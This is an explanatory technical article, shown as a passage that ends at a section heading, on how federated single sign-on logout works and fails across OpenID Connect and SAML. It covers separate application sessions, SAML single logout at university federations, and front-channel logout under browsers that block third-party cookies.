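# Identity-provider logout and application sessions in federated single sign-on

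## How one sign-in creates many separate sessions

Federated single sign-on lets a person sign in at one service and then use many others without typing another password. The service that checks who is signing in is called the identity provider. Google is an identity provider for many consumer websites, while companies and universities run their own or rent one, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID. The services that rely on the identity provider's check are called applications. Most of them use one of two standards, SAML or the newer OpenID Connect.

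After sign-in, an application usually has no further contact with the identity provider. It stores its own cookie in the browser (a short string that the browser returns with every request) and admits whoever presents that cookie until it expires. *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?* (Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues, 2018), a study of account hijacking through single sign-on, describes this as the normal outcome, except at applications that require a fresh sign-in for every session. As a result, a person's application sessions do not necessarily end when the identity provider ends its own session, according to *General-Purpose IdPs*, a chapter of the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute.

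### One sign-in, step by step

Suppose Ines, an employee, opens her company's project tracker in the morning. The tracker uses the most common form of OpenID Connect, which *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) calls the authorization code flow.

1. Ines clicks "sign in". The tracker's server responds with a redirect, which sends her browser to the identity provider. The address carries the tracker's registered name, the address to return to, the permissions the tracker wants, and a random value that the tracker will check on her return.
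2. The identity provider looks for its own cookie in the browser. If there is none, it shows a login page, checks her password and any second factor, and sets one. If an earlier sign-in left a cookie there, it may skip the page altogether. It may also show a consent page, unless she or an administrator has already agreed.
3. The identity provider redirects the browser back to the tracker with an authorization code, a short string in the address.
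4. The tracker's server sends that code straight to the identity provider's server, along with credentials of its own. The browser plays no part in this exchange.
5. The identity provider replies with an ID token and an access token, and sometimes a refresh token as well.
6. The tracker checks that the ID token comes from the right identity provider, names the tracker as its audience and has not expired. It then reads the subject identifier (`sub`), the identity provider's stable name for Ines's account.
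7. The tracker sets its own cookie. Ines now has an application session.

The ID token is a signed statement that a particular account authenticated at a particular identity provider. Its expiry time limits how long the application may accept the token as proof of a sign-in, but does not limit the session that follows. In the specification's sample token, the expiry falls 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, after issue. People often misread the expiry time. Michael Jones, one of the specification's editors, noticed the confusion and proposed a clearer wording (Jones, in *Clarify meaning of exp claim in ID Token*), and the current text has a note on the point.

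In a typical SAML sign-in, the identity provider sends the browser a signed XML document, called an assertion. The browser delivers it to the application, so there is no code to exchange and no access or refresh token. The application checks the assertion and then sets its own cookie, as the tracker did.

When Ines opens the expenses system ten minutes later, the sequence runs again, but at step 2 the identity provider finds its cookie, so she sees only a few quick redirects. The expenses system gets its own ID token and sets its own cookie. By lunchtime she may have one session at the identity provider and ten at applications, each with its own expiry time.

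### What exists afterwards

Four kinds of thing can outlast the sign-in, and they differ in who is able to end them.

| | Issued by | Kept where | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-provider session | Identity provider | Cookie in the browser, usually with a record on the identity provider's server | The identity provider, or the person by logging out there |
| Application session | Application | A different cookie in the same browser, often with a record on the application's server | The application, or the person by logging out there; the identity provider can only send a request |
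| Access token | Identity provider | The application's server, or the device for mobile apps and apps that run in the browser | It expires by itself; an earlier end requires the service that receives it to check for revocation |
| Refresh token | Identity provider | Same places as the access token | The identity provider, by refusing the next exchange |

In its instructions for cutting off a user, Microsoft warns that Entra ID cannot directly revoke a session token that an application issued (the second row), and that the application might never send the user back to Entra ID while that token is valid. Clearing the browser's cookies is no substitute for a logout, because it removes only one copy of the string. A copy that someone stole earlier will still open the application unless the application has cancelled the session on its side.

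Software uses access and refresh tokens. To read Ines's calendar, the tracker presents an access token to the calendar's programming interface. Entra ID's access tokens last one hour by default. After that, the tracker exchanges its refresh token for a new access token, and Entra ID checks each time whether Ines is still allowed in. A program using tokens therefore has to return to the identity provider every hour or so, while a browser with an application cookie may not return all day. Microsoft is also adding continuous access evaluation, which lets applications built for it reject a token before the hour is up.

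An application can also ask for offline access by adding `offline_access` to the permissions in step 1. Sakimura and colleagues define this as a request for a refresh token that works even when the user is not logged in. The identity provider must obtain consent for it, and previously saved consent is not always enough. A calendar that synchronises overnight needs offline access, as does an AI agent that continues a task after its user has gone home.

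Offline access is supposed to survive a logout. Jones and Bradley (2023) specify in *OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0 incorporating errata set 1* that refresh tokens issued without offline access should be revoked when the session ends, and that those issued with it normally should not be. Auth0, which sells login services to application developers, cites this rule in a support article, *Refresh Token with Token Flow (/oauth/token) Still Works after Back-Channel Logout*, to explain why refresh tokens still work after the session has ended.

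One account can also have several identity-provider sessions. If Ines signs in on her laptop and again on her phone, the identity provider holds two sessions, and applications may have opened sessions from each. *OpenID Connect Front-Channel Logout 1.0* (Jones, 2022) defines a session identifier (`sid`) to tell them apart. At any one application, her subject identifier is the same on both devices, but the session identifier differs. Logging out on the laptop need not end her sessions on the phone. For a lost phone, Microsoft Entra ID has a command that resets a date on the account, which invalidates the user's refresh tokens and Entra ID's own browser session cookies on every device. The command does not invalidate session cookies set by applications.

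### Five actions that people confuse

Logging out of the application ends its session but leaves the identity provider's session open. If Ines logs out of the tracker and clicks "sign in" again, she will probably get back in without a password, because the identity provider's cookie is still in her browser. NIST's *Session Management* warns that the same thing can happen when an application session times out. An application that needs more certainty can request a fresh login or set a maximum age, in seconds, for the last one.

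If Ines logs out of the identity provider instead, the tracker and the expenses system stay open, but she will need her password for any application she has not yet opened that day.

Single logout is meant to end the identity-provider session and all the application sessions created from it with one action. For that to work, every application has to receive a logout message and act on it. SAML has a protocol for this, and OpenID Connect has more than one.

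Withdrawing an application's permission is a separate action, which the user takes on an account page at the identity provider, usually from a list of connected applications. It is meant to end the application's right to obtain data and tokens from the identity provider and does not involve the application's own cookie. Ghasemisharif and colleagues showed in 2018 that on popular single sign-on systems an attacker could keep access to a victim's application accounts after the victim had withdrawn permission.

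Administrators typically disable an account when an employee is dismissed or a password is compromised. Microsoft's instructions for Entra ID are to disable the user, revoke the user's refresh tokens, and disable the user's devices. The user can then get no new tokens for any application tied to Entra ID, but applications that rely on access tokens don't shut the user out until the current token expires, and those that rely on cookies don't do so until the cookie expires. An application can act sooner if it receives account changes through provisioning and has been configured to end sessions in response. Provisioning copies these changes to applications automatically, and Entra ID typically runs it every 20 to 40 minutes.

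### A worked example

Ines signs in to the tracker at 09:00 and logs out of the identity provider at 10:00. The tracker's cookie is valid for 12 hours from sign-in, even if she is inactive, and nobody has set up single logout. The tracker also has offline access to her calendar through access tokens that expire after an hour. The tracker most recently renewed one at 09:45.

| Time | The tracker, in Ines's browser | An application she has not opened yet | The tracker's access to her calendar |
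|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | Open, with 10 hours 59 minutes left | Login page | Works, on the token from 09:45 |
| 14:00 | Open, with 7 hours left | Login page | Works, on a newer token |
| 21:01 | Closed since 21:00; the tracker redirects her to the identity provider's login page | Login page | Works, on a newer token |

The second column applies to anyone using Ines's computer. A colleague who sits down at it at 14:00, while it is unlocked, can edit projects in her name, and so can a thief with a copy of the cookie. Ines logged out four hours earlier and probably doesn't know this is possible.

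The last column results from offline access, which Ines agreed to. If the tracker's refresh token had been issued without offline access, an identity provider that follows Jones and Bradley's rule would have revoked it at 10:00, and calendar access would have ended at 10:45, when the last access token expired.

If Ines had never logged out and her identity-provider session were still active at 21:01, the tracker would have redirected her to the identity provider and signed her back in within a second or two, with a new cookie valid until 09:01 the next morning. If an administrator had instead disabled her account at 10:00 and revoked her refresh tokens, the background software would have lost its calendar access by 10:45. Her browser session would still have run until 21:00, more than ten hours longer, unless provisioning had notified the tracker and the tracker had ended the session.

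### Why applications keep sessions of their own

Applications don't check with the identity provider on every request because a single web page can set off dozens of requests, and a trip for each would make every application slow. OpenID Connect does let an application check whether the person still has a session by silently repeating the sign-in request, with an instruction to show no login page. *OpenID Connect Session Management 1.0* (de Medeiros, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) objects that this causes network traffic, which is a problem on mobile devices. It instead specifies a hidden frame in the application's page that checks for changes inside the browser, every five seconds in the sample code. This method has problems in browsers that block third-party cookies.

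Separate sessions also let people keep working when the identity provider is down. If applications had to check with it at every click, an outage would lock everyone out of all of them at once. With separate sessions, an outage only blocks new sign-ins. Many applications also accept several identity providers or their own passwords, and it is simpler to run one kind of session for all of them. Separate sessions also prevent the identity provider from seeing every page a user views.

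Sessions are also subject to time limits. NIST distinguishes an overall timeout, which counts from the last authentication, from an inactivity timeout, which counts from the user's last activity. The right limits depend on the application, the device and the place where people use it. A payroll system on a shared terminal, for example, needs shorter limits than an application that only displays a lunch menu. IBM's WebSphere, a server for business applications, ended each OpenID Connect session when the ID token expired, and administrators could not change this. IBM issued a fix, explaining that administrators may want sessions to last longer.

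More recent work lets the identity provider influence how long an application session lasts. A draft profile for companies, the OpenID Foundation's *IPSIE SL1* (2025), requires the identity provider to state the expected length of the application session in seconds, and notes that OpenID Connect had no field for this. Auth0 now supports a related field that gives the expiry as a time. It works with Okta and with OpenID Connect identity providers in general, but not with Entra ID, because Microsoft does not send the field. If Ines's identity provider had sent a limit of 17:00 and the tracker had applied it, her session there would have closed four hours earlier. It would still have been open at 14:00, because the identity provider would have sent that limit at 09:00, an hour before she logged out. To close the tracker session at 10:00, the identity provider would have had to send the tracker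 a new message.

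## SAML single logout in university federations

SAML 2.0 has included a logout message since 2005. Universities are a good test of it because they rely heavily on SAML and many of their students sign in on shared computers. A university usually joins a federation, such as Haka in Finland or InCommon in the United States, whose member universities and service suppliers agree to accept one another's SAML messages. eduGAIN (2025), which links national federations, listed 6,194 identity providers and 3,852 applications in October 2025. A student's identity provider and the applications she uses therefore often belong to different organisations, and nobody is in charge of all of them.

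### The messages

In SAML's core document, OASIS (2005), the standards body behind SAML, defines two messages for single logout. A `LogoutRequest` tells the receiver that a session is over. A `LogoutResponse` reports what the receiver did about it. The request can contain:

- `NameID`, the name by which the identity provider and the application both know the account. It does the job that the subject identifier does in OpenID Connect.
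- `SessionIndex`, a label for one session between the user and the identity provider. The application received this label at sign-in.
- An expiry time. A sign-in message sometimes arrives after the logout that should have cancelled it, so the application has to keep applying the request to late arrivals until the request expires.
- A reason, such as the user's own wish, an administrator's decision or a timeout.

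The logout response has a two-level status. A top-level `Success` from the identity provider means only that it ended its own session. If any application did not confirm its logout, the identity provider must add the second-level status `PartialLogout`. A response can therefore contain both codes, in which case at least one application may still have an open session. The status does not identify which one.

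### Starting at an application or at the identity provider

Suppose Leo, a student, is using a library computer. He has signed in to a course registration system, the library's article portal and a course wiki, all through his university's identity provider. He clicks a link in the registration system that logs him out of everything. OASIS (2005) sets out the sequence in a companion document on SAML profiles:

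1. The registration system looks up the `SessionIndex` from Leo's sign-in and redirects his browser to the identity provider with a signed `LogoutRequest`.
2. The identity provider checks the request, finds the session and lists the other applications that Leo opened from it. These are the portal and the wiki.
3. The identity provider redirects the browser to the portal with a `LogoutRequest` of its own. The browser sends the portal's cookie along with it, so the portal can tell which session to end. The portal ends it and redirects the browser back with a `LogoutResponse`.
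4. The same exchange takes place with the wiki.
5. The identity provider ends its own session and redirects the browser to the registration system with a final `LogoutResponse`. The registration system tells Leo how it went.

If Leo starts from the identity provider's logout page instead, the sequence begins at step 2, with three applications to contact. The identity provider then sends no final response in step 5, because no application asked for one. Scott Cantor, a developer of Shibboleth, the open-source SAML software that many universities run, pointed out that there is no partial-logout status in this case either. The identity provider has to tell the user the result itself.

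### When the second application never answers

Suppose Leo does start from the logout page, and the portal's server is down. The identity provider sends his browser to the registration system, which ends its session and sends the browser back. The identity provider then sends the browser to the portal, which doesn't respond, and the browser eventually displays an error page. Nothing redirects the browser back to the identity provider, so the wiki never receives a logout request. Shibboleth's *SLOIssues*, a warning to anyone considering single logout, describes this failure and adds that neither the identity provider nor the application can then explain to the user what happened. Ping Identity, which sells identity software, warns its customers that an error at one site may keep other sites from receiving their logout requests.

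The identity provider's own session may also survive. OASIS recommends that the identity provider contact the applications first and end its own session last. An identity provider that does this through a plain chain of redirects never reaches the last step in this case. Other identity providers end their own session first. If Leo had started the logout at the registration system, his session there might also have survived, because according to Shibboleth's account, the application that starts a logout ends its own session only after the final response.

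The identity provider can keep its page on the screen and load each logout request in a separate frame, which can prevent one unresponsive application from blocking logout from the others. Shibboleth's *LogoutConfiguration*, the manual page for the current identity provider, describes this design and its weaknesses. The exchange generally fails with an application that refuses to load inside another site's frame, and browsers that block third-party cookies cause further trouble. Shibboleth's developers also believe the page cannot be made accessible to people with disabilities.

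SAML also allows the identity provider to send its requests over the back channel, using SOAP, a format for XML messages between servers. The identity provider's server calls the registration system, which confirms. It then calls the portal, but the request times out. Finally, it calls the wiki, which confirms, and the identity provider ends its own session. Leo's browser stays on the identity provider's page throughout.

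| | Browser redirects | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Registration system | Ends | Ends |
| Article portal | Survives | Survives |
| Course wiki | Survives, because no request arrives | Ends |
| Identity-provider session | Survives if the identity provider ends it last | Ends |
| What Leo sees | The browser's error page | A page that can tell him the portal did not confirm |

With redirects, the next student at that computer can edit the wiki as Leo. If the identity-provider session is still active, she can also open applications Leo hadn't used that day.

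SOAP logout requires more from each application because the request comes from the identity provider's server, without the browser's cookie. An application that stores the whole session in that cookie has nothing on its server to delete. Applications that store sessions on the server must be able to find the right one from the `NameID` and `SessionIndex`.

Shibboleth's software on an application's server keeps a session, and the application often keeps a second one, which single logout must also end. *SLOIssues* gives developers two options. They can drop the application's own session and rely on Shibboleth's, or they can index their sessions by Shibboleth's session number and write a script that ends the right one when Shibboleth calls it. According to the same page, many developers have said they are unwilling to do this work.

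OASIS advises an application to start a logout through the browser if the user is present, because the identity provider can then contact the other applications through either the browser or SOAP. If the application starts the logout over SOAP, the identity provider has no browser to redirect and can reach only the applications that accept SOAP.

In principle, SOAP also lets an administrator end another user's sessions. Redirects are little use for this because the administrator's browser lacks the user's cookies. But Shibboleth's administrative logout ends only the identity-provider session, and according to its manual, that is all that will ever be practical.

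### Why a second session survives

Leo is also signed in on his laptop at home, so the registration system has two sessions for him, labelled 17 for the library computer and 42 for the laptop. When he logs out at the library, the registration system must include at least one `SessionIndex` in its logout request, and it sends 17. The identity provider ends the session that label refers to and contacts the applications Leo opened from it. If the wiki also has a session from each computer, it ends only the one from the library.

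The number 17 labels the session at the identity provider and need not correspond to anything in the wiki. OASIS recommends labels that applications cannot use to track one person across services, so each application may have a different label for the same identity-provider session. The 2005 wording defined the label in a logout request as one that "indexes this session at the message recipient", which could be misread as the application's own session. OASIS's *SAML V2.0 Errata* (2009) replaced this definition with one that refers to the session between the user and the identity provider.

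An identity provider may leave out the `SessionIndex` to end all of a user's sessions, and an application that receives such a request must end every session it has for that account. Leo's laptop session at the wiki would then end too. But an application that Leo opened only from the laptop might get no request, because the core document tells the identity provider to contact the applications it vouched to in its *current* session. To reach that application, the identity provider would have to search for Leo's other sessions, which its software may not support. *Implementing SLO and help on finding out authenitcated service providers* (2009), by the developer of an early logout feature for Shibboleth, reports that the programming interface could not retrieve several sessions for one person.

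### Ordinary failures

Single logout can also fail when every server is up. IBM's *SAML partial single logout*, a support note for its Tivoli federation software, traces one such failure to the format of the `NameID`. The identity provider had used email addresses at sign-in. At logout, the software could not find the format in the session and assumed the default, a "persistent" identifier, which it looks up in a table of aliases. The table was empty because sign-in by email address doesn't need it, so the software could not identify which applications to contact and reported a partial logout. The remedy is to record the email format when the user signs in.

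Another problem is how an application should answer a logout request if its session has already ended. Kyle Meadors raised this with the OASIS committee in 2009, in *handling of multiple SP logout*, on behalf of the company preparing to test whether different suppliers' SAML products work together. Two applications, A and B, share an identity-provider session. The user logs out of B, and B does not tell the identity provider. When the user then starts a single logout at A, B receives a request to end a session it no longer has.

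The committee's members did not settle on one answer. Scott Cantor (2009), in *handling of multiple SP logout*, replied that B should report success for the user's sake, but that nobody could require this, because an application need not remember a session it has ended. Robert Philpott of the security company RSA thought either success or an error was permissible. Thomas Wisniewski of Entrust, another security company, preferred an error indicating that the sender was at fault, since B cannot distinguish this request from one with an invented session label. Philpott strongly disagreed, because the identity provider had done nothing wrong. On Shibboleth's developer list a few weeks earlier, La Joie (2009), in *Steps towards SLO*, had also written that B should answer "Success".

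Two applications in the same state can therefore return different responses and both comply with the standard. If B returns an error, the identity provider must report a partial logout to A, and the user gets a warning about an open session that does not exist. Meadors suggested disabling B's logout address to produce a partial logout reliably for the test.

The software that displays the result can also introduce errors. According to Shibboleth's issue tracker, its software for applications once could not distinguish a full success from a partial one, and the developers later gave each outcome its own page. The current identity provider can show a green tick or a red cross beside each application, but according to its manual, administrators should expect many wrong marks of both kinds and should avoid showing them to users. The identity provider also has to estimate how long each application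 session will last so that it can eventually delete its record of the session. If an application requests a logout after the record is deleted, the request will probably fail.

### What happened at Finnish universities

In *Logout in Single Sign-on Systems* (2013), Sanna Suoranta of Aalto University and colleagues tested what logout did at "commonly used" services in the Haka federation. They do not say how many services they tested, but they report five cases in detail, tracing which sessions and cookies each logout removed and whether a user could get back in without a password. None of the services implemented single logout.

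| Service | What logout ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Oodi, for grades and course sign-up at half of Finland's universities | The application's own session | Shibboleth's session on Oodi's server, valid for eight hours, and the identity-provider session |
| Nelli, the universities' library portal | The identity-provider session and Shibboleth's session on the portal's server | The portal's own session |
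| Aalto University's wiki | Shibboleth's session on the wiki's server | The identity-provider session |
| Noppa, for course pages | Noppa's sessions and the identity-provider session | Sessions at other applications |
| A service no longer in use | The user chose whether to end the identity-provider session too | Sessions at other applications |

The main result was almost inevitable because Shibboleth's identity provider, then in version 2, did not support SAML logout, so there was no single logout for the applications to take part in. The wiki still sent its users through a SAML logout that the identity provider could not process, then told them that they had successfully logged out. Anyone who used the browser next could open the wiki, or any other service that used the same identity provider, without a password.

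The table shows that several services could not log users out even of the service itself. At Oodi and Nelli, a user who logged out and then clicked the login button was logged straight back in. Oodi had a notice on its front page advising users to close all their browser windows, and the identity provider showed Nelli's users similar advice. Suoranta and colleagues considered this almost satisfactory, although the server sessions lasted until they timed out.

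### What has changed since

Most of the change has been in the software. Version 2.4 of Shibboleth's identity provider introduced a very limited logout that ended only the identity-provider session. Version 3.2 added single logout, according to Shibboleth's *LogoutConfiguration* for that version. Developers also no longer have to write the application's side from scratch. Spring's *Performing Single Logout* explains how to set up single logout in Spring Security, a common framework for Java applications, for logouts that start at either the application or the identity provider. Entra ID also accepts SAML logout requests, and Microsoft's *Single Sign-Out SAML Protocol* documents the format.

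OASIS also published an extension that lets an application mark a logout request as needing no response. The identity provider can then keep the user on its own page instead of sending the browser back to the application.

It is less clear how many services use single logout. *Thinking in possibilities for federated log out* (den Reijer and Makioui, 2017) is the closest thing to a follow-up of the Finnish study. It examined SURFconext, a Dutch hub that then connected 173 identity providers with 800 applications. Its operator, SURFnet, had decided not to support logout as SAML specifies it. Den Reijer and Makioui built a laboratory set-up with one identity provider and three applications, all running the same open-source SAML software, and a single logout ended every session. In a simpler test with one application, logout also worked with two versions of Microsoft's self-hosted identity provider.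 These results show that the protocol works when every party supports it and responds, but the study did not test the 800 live applications.

Shibboleth's developers remain unenthusiastic about single logout. The current manual calls it a "best-effort attempt", warns administrators not to treat it as a security feature, and adds, "It has no future." Single logout may still be around for some time, since Shibboleth's *ProfileConfiguration-SAML2.Logout* describes support for it in application software that the project has not yet released.

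### Whether to offer it at all

Some of the people who know single logout best advise against offering it, partly because redirects break and partly because users do not understand what the button does. People have learned that "log out" closes the application in front of them. *SLOIssues* gives the example of a student who is registering for courses and opens library material to check what a course covers. She logs out of the library when she finishes, and this also ends her session in the registration system. A distinctive button could warn her, but every application would have to display the same one, and a company that sells to hundreds of universities will not redesign its pages for each.

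Evidence on what users expect from logout is thin and conflicting. Suoranta and colleagues cite an earlier usability study in which students in particular expected single sign-on to come with single logout. The five service suppliers that den Reijer and Makioui interviewed all said that users expect to log out of only the application they are using. The researchers had meant to ask users directly but ran out of time, so the suppliers' answers are second-hand.

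The University of Illinois chose a compromise because of the risk of lost work. Under the campus standard described in its *Shibboleth, How to configure Shibboleth logout behavior*, logging out of an application ends the sessions there and at the identity provider but leaves other applications open. A user who returns to the application has to enter a password, and unsaved work in other tabs is safe. *SLOIssues* lists the same arrangement under "A Non-solution" because users can't tell what they are still signed in to, so they may walk away from a computer with open sessions. It also says that an application that does this protects itself at the expense of all the others. Both documents describe real effects, but Illinois's policy suits someone with their own laptop much better than someone using a shared library computer.

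Organisations also disagree about when a session should end. In *Single Logout*, Cirrus Identity, which sells sign-in services to universities, treats this as a business policy problem. It says that single logout doesn't work unless the organisations on both sides have compatible rules, and that it can give a false sense of security. Cirrus recommends shorter sessions and more frequent sign-ins instead. It reports that InCommon requires identity providers only to have an address where applications can send a logout request.

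Participants in a working call at Internet2, the American research-network organisation that runs InCommon, wanted identity providers to offer some form of logout because customers insist on logout links, but they found no support for requiring any particular result. An identity provider could do nothing, end only its own session, or also log the user out of some or all applications. The participants reserved complete logout for an organisation that has some control over all the applications and can guarantee that they will respond. However, an identity provider that accepts a logout request but keeps its own session open would have to return an error.

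The counterargument is that people share computers. Suoranta and colleagues call a correct single logout extremely important on shared machines such as those in a university library. They think logging out of one application is often more practical on a personal computer, and propose that every service offer both. Peter Schober argued similarly on Shibboleth's developer list in 2009 that universities should give users whatever ways to end a session they can, and that those who still walk away without logging out have only themselves to blame. Cantor (2009), in *Steps towards SLO*, replied that more ways of doing something don't help confused people, and that a single approach is much more likely to work.

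For years that single approach was to close the browser, and *SLOIssues* still recommends this after almost any failed logout. It no longer works reliably because most browsers now keep their cookies when they close, according to Shibboleth's current manual. Shorter sessions help only once they expire, and the next student may sit down within a minute. A library can set its computers to erase all browser data between users, which protects Leo from the next student even if the portal is down. A student who borrows a friend's laptop has no such protection and has to remember which applications she opened and log out of each one separately.

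## OpenID Connect front-channel logout and browsers that block third-party cookies

OpenID Connect has one specification for starting a logout and three for notifying applications of it. An identity provider and an application can use any of the three that both support. Front-channel logout is the easiest for many applications to add because it only requires a web page that deletes the application's own cookie. The page needs access to the cookie to delete it, but several browsers now block that access.

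### How a logout starts

Ines has the tracker and the expenses system open on her laptop and clicks "log out" in the tracker. Jones, de Medeiros and colleagues (2022), in *OpenID Connect RP-Initiated Logout 1.0*, set out what should follow:

1. The tracker redirects her browser to the identity provider's logout address. The request should include the ID token from her sign-in, as a hint about who is logging out. It can also include an address for her return.
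2. The identity provider checks that it issued the token. It should accept an expired one, but if the token's `sid` matches no current or recent session, it should treat the request as suspect.
3. The identity provider should ask Ines whether she wants to log out there as well. It must ask if the tracker sent no ID token, or one from a different session or user.
4. If she says yes, the identity provider ends its own session and notifies the applications she signed in to, including the tracker.
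5. The identity provider sends her browser back to the tracker, but only if the return address exactly matches one that the tracker registered.

The question in step 3 protects against forged requests. Without it, any web page could redirect its visitors to the logout address and end their sessions. The question also helps people on shared machines, who may expect a logout in one application to log them out completely.

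The tracker can end its own session before step 1 or wait for the notification in step 4. Waiting is risky because Ines may say no in step 3, in which case no notification follows, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some notification methods are "unreliable". If the notification fails, Ines is still signed in to the application where she clicked "log out".

### One hidden frame per application

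To receive front-channel notifications, an application registers a logout address with the identity provider. The identity provider tracks which applications the user has entered, sometimes with what Jones calls a "visited sites" cookie. At logout, it builds a page with a hidden frame for each of those applications, which loads the application's logout address. The frames load in parallel, so one unresponsive server does not delay the others, whereas it can with SAML redirects.

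In the specification's example, the application's logout address is `https://rp.example.org/frontchannel_logout`. If the application requires session details, the identity provider appends two parameters to that address: `iss`, its own identifier (`https://server.example.com`), and `sid`, the session identifier (a long string that begins with `08a5019c`).

The application may compare both values with those in the ID token it received at sign-in and ignore the request if they differ. Otherwise it clears all session data, including cookies and data in the browser's local storage. It should also tell the browser not to cache the reply, because a cached reply could interfere with the next logout.

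Some applications act as identity providers for other applications. When such an application receives a logout request, it can return a page with nested frames that pass the logout on to those applications.

### Why the cookie does not arrive

While the frames load, Ines's address bar shows the identity provider's domain. The tracker's frame comes from a different domain, so the browser treats the tracker's cookie as third-party. Browser makers restrict third-party cookies because advertisers use them to follow people from site to site.

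If the browser withholds the cookie, the tracker receives a request at its logout address but cannot identify which session to end. The frame cannot delete the cookie from the browser either. When Ines returns to the tracker's own tab, the browser sends the cookie as usual and she is still signed in.

The tracker could use the `sid` to identify her session without the cookie, but only if it stores sessions on its server and can look them up by `sid`. Developers often choose front-channel logout to avoid building that kind of session store.

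Applications can also cause this failure through their own cookie settings. The browser sends a `SameSite=Lax` cookie when the user follows a link to the application, but not when another site loads the application in a frame. Chrome treats cookies without a `SameSite` setting as `Lax`. A developer can lift this restriction with `SameSite=None`.

Lifting it removes a defence against cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send an application a request that includes the visitor's cookie. If the tracker sets its session cookie to `None` and has no other defence, a page in another tab could edit projects as Ines. A hostile page could also load the tracker's logout address and silently log her out. The tracker can prevent forged logouts by requiring and checking `sid`, which an attacker should be unable to guess, but this check doesn't protect the tracker's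 other pages.

### What the working group decided

The group that maintains OpenID Connect discussed blocked third-party cookies in issue 1003 of its public tracker, *Document possible impacts of disabling third-party cookies on front-channel logout*. A contributor who had written his own implementation concluded that there was "no workaround" for front-channel logout and that applications should also support back-channel logout where the identity provider offers it. Jones proposed a warning, and the final specification of September 2022 includes it. The warning recommends that developers include code to detect the failure and, if possible, tell the user that the logouts could not be performed. It leaves the details to developers because browsers keep changing.

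A more ambitious proposal followed in issue 1149, *Front-channel logout that doesn't rely on cookies*. Its proposer wanted each frame to carry a logout token, the signed message that back-channel logout uses. The application could then identify the session without a cookie, and forged logouts would fail. Front-channel logout would also still work for an application behind a firewall, which the proposer saw as its major advantage.

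Another participant replied that developers prefer the front channel for a different reason. The cookie comes with the request, so a simple page that deletes it is enough. With a token, the application would need to store sessions, or a list of revoked sessions, on its server. The group put the proposal on hold after a call on 9 April 2020 because it would have needed a new specification. More than two years later, someone repeated in the same issue that anyone who wanted this fourth logout mechanism should write the specification for it.

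The later discussion also produced a two-cookie workaround. The main session cookie stays on `Lax`, and a second cookie, set to `None`, holds a random value that must match one recorded in the first. The application admits only browsers that present both. At logout, the frame deletes the second cookie, which makes the first one useless. This avoids exposing the main cookie to forgery, but it doesn't help in a browser that blocks third-party cookies, because the frame can't delete the second cookie there.

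### What the identity provider can find out

A SAML application returns a `LogoutResponse`, but OpenID Connect front-channel logout has no equivalent. The identity provider's page can detect that a frame has finished loading, but it cannot distinguish a successful logout from an error page because it cannot read the contents of a frame from another domain.

The application may also be unable to detect whether the logout succeeded, because a request without a cookie looks the same whether Ines logged out of the tracker an hour ago or her browser withheld the cookie. Under the specification, logging out a user who is already logged out counts as a success, so an application that counts every request without a cookie as a success will miss the logouts that failed because the browser withheld the cookie.

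Detection code has to separate the two cases. The contributor to issue 1003 used a ready-made test of whether the browser accepts third-party cookies. For Chrome, *PSA* (Lin, 2025), a notice to developers from the Chromium team, recommends Storage Access Headers, which let a server determine whether a framed request has access to its cookies. The application then has the result, but Ines is looking at the identity provider's page, and the specification defines no message for passing the result between them. Unless the two have a private arrangement for this, the identity provider can accurately report to her only that it tried to contact the tracker.

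### Polling the identity provider instead

OpenID Connect Session Management reverses the arrangement and puts a hidden frame from the identity provider inside the application's page. At sign-in, the application receives a "session state", which is a hash of its registered name, its web origin, the user's login status in that browser and a random salt. A script in the application's page regularly sends this value to the frame, which recalculates the hash from its own cookie or browser storage and returns "unchanged" or "changed". After "changed", the application silently repeats the sign-in request, and if it does not get an ID token for the same user, it treats the user as logged out. Because the identity provider is the third party here, the browser may withhold its cookie. The frame may then return "changed" every time, and de Medeiros and colleagues warn that the application may re-authenticate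 in an endless loop. If the frame returns "error" instead, the application must not re-authenticate, which prevents the loop but leaves the application unable to detect a logout. *Third Party Cookies*, published by the sign-in software supplier Duende Software, recommends back-channel logout to a server component instead.

### Safari, Firefox and Chrome in 2026

Safari blocks all third-party cookies by default. According to WebKit, the project that develops Safari's engine, a site can get access only through the Storage Access API, which lets a frame request its cookies, or through a temporary fix for pop-up windows. The API normally requires a click inside the frame, and a user can't click in a hidden logout frame. Safari 26.2 also supports "partitioned" cookies, which embedded sites can opt in to. These don't solve the problem because, according to WebKit, each is available only under the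 top-level site where it was set. A partitioned cookie that the tracker sets inside the identity provider's page is separate from the one that keeps Ines signed in at the tracker.

Firefox gives embedded content a separate set of cookies for each site that embeds it. This has been the default since version 103, according to MDN's *State Partitioning*, and Mozilla's *Total Cookie Protection* confirms that it applies in standard mode. The tracker's logout frame can therefore use cookies, but not the one from Ines's session.

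Firefox makes a 30-day exception for some redirects. If one site sends the user to a second, and the user interacts there and quickly returns, the second site can use its normal cookies when embedded in the first. When Ines types her password at the identity provider, the exception can let the provider use its cookies inside the tracker's page, which helps Session Management. But front-channel logout needs the tracker to have access to its cookies inside the identity provider's page. MDN also warns developers not to rely on such exceptions.

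Chrome still allows third-party cookies in ordinary windows but blocks them by default in Incognito windows. Google had planned to remove them, but in April 2025 it announced that it would keep the existing choice in Chrome's settings and not introduce a new prompt (Chavez, 2025, *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*). Some documentation is out of date. In July 2026, Duende Software's page still listed blocking as a future change in Chrome.

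Google announced in October 2025 that it was retiring most of the technologies it had built to replace third-party cookies (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). Chrome had also blocked third-party cookies for 1% of users as a test, and Lin wrote that the team expected to finish restoring them by about the end of 2025. Google's current help page, *Delete, allow, and manage cookies in Chrome*, still lists both options.

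The table shows whether the tracker's session cookie reaches its logout frame under each browser's default settings.

| | Different domains, `SameSite=None` | Different domains, `SameSite=Lax` | Same parent domain, either setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safari | No | No | Yes |
| Firefox | No, apart from temporary exceptions | No | Yes |
| Chrome, ordinary window | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome, Incognito | No | No | Yes |

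The last column works because browsers treat subdomains of one domain as the same site.

### Two failures that developers reported

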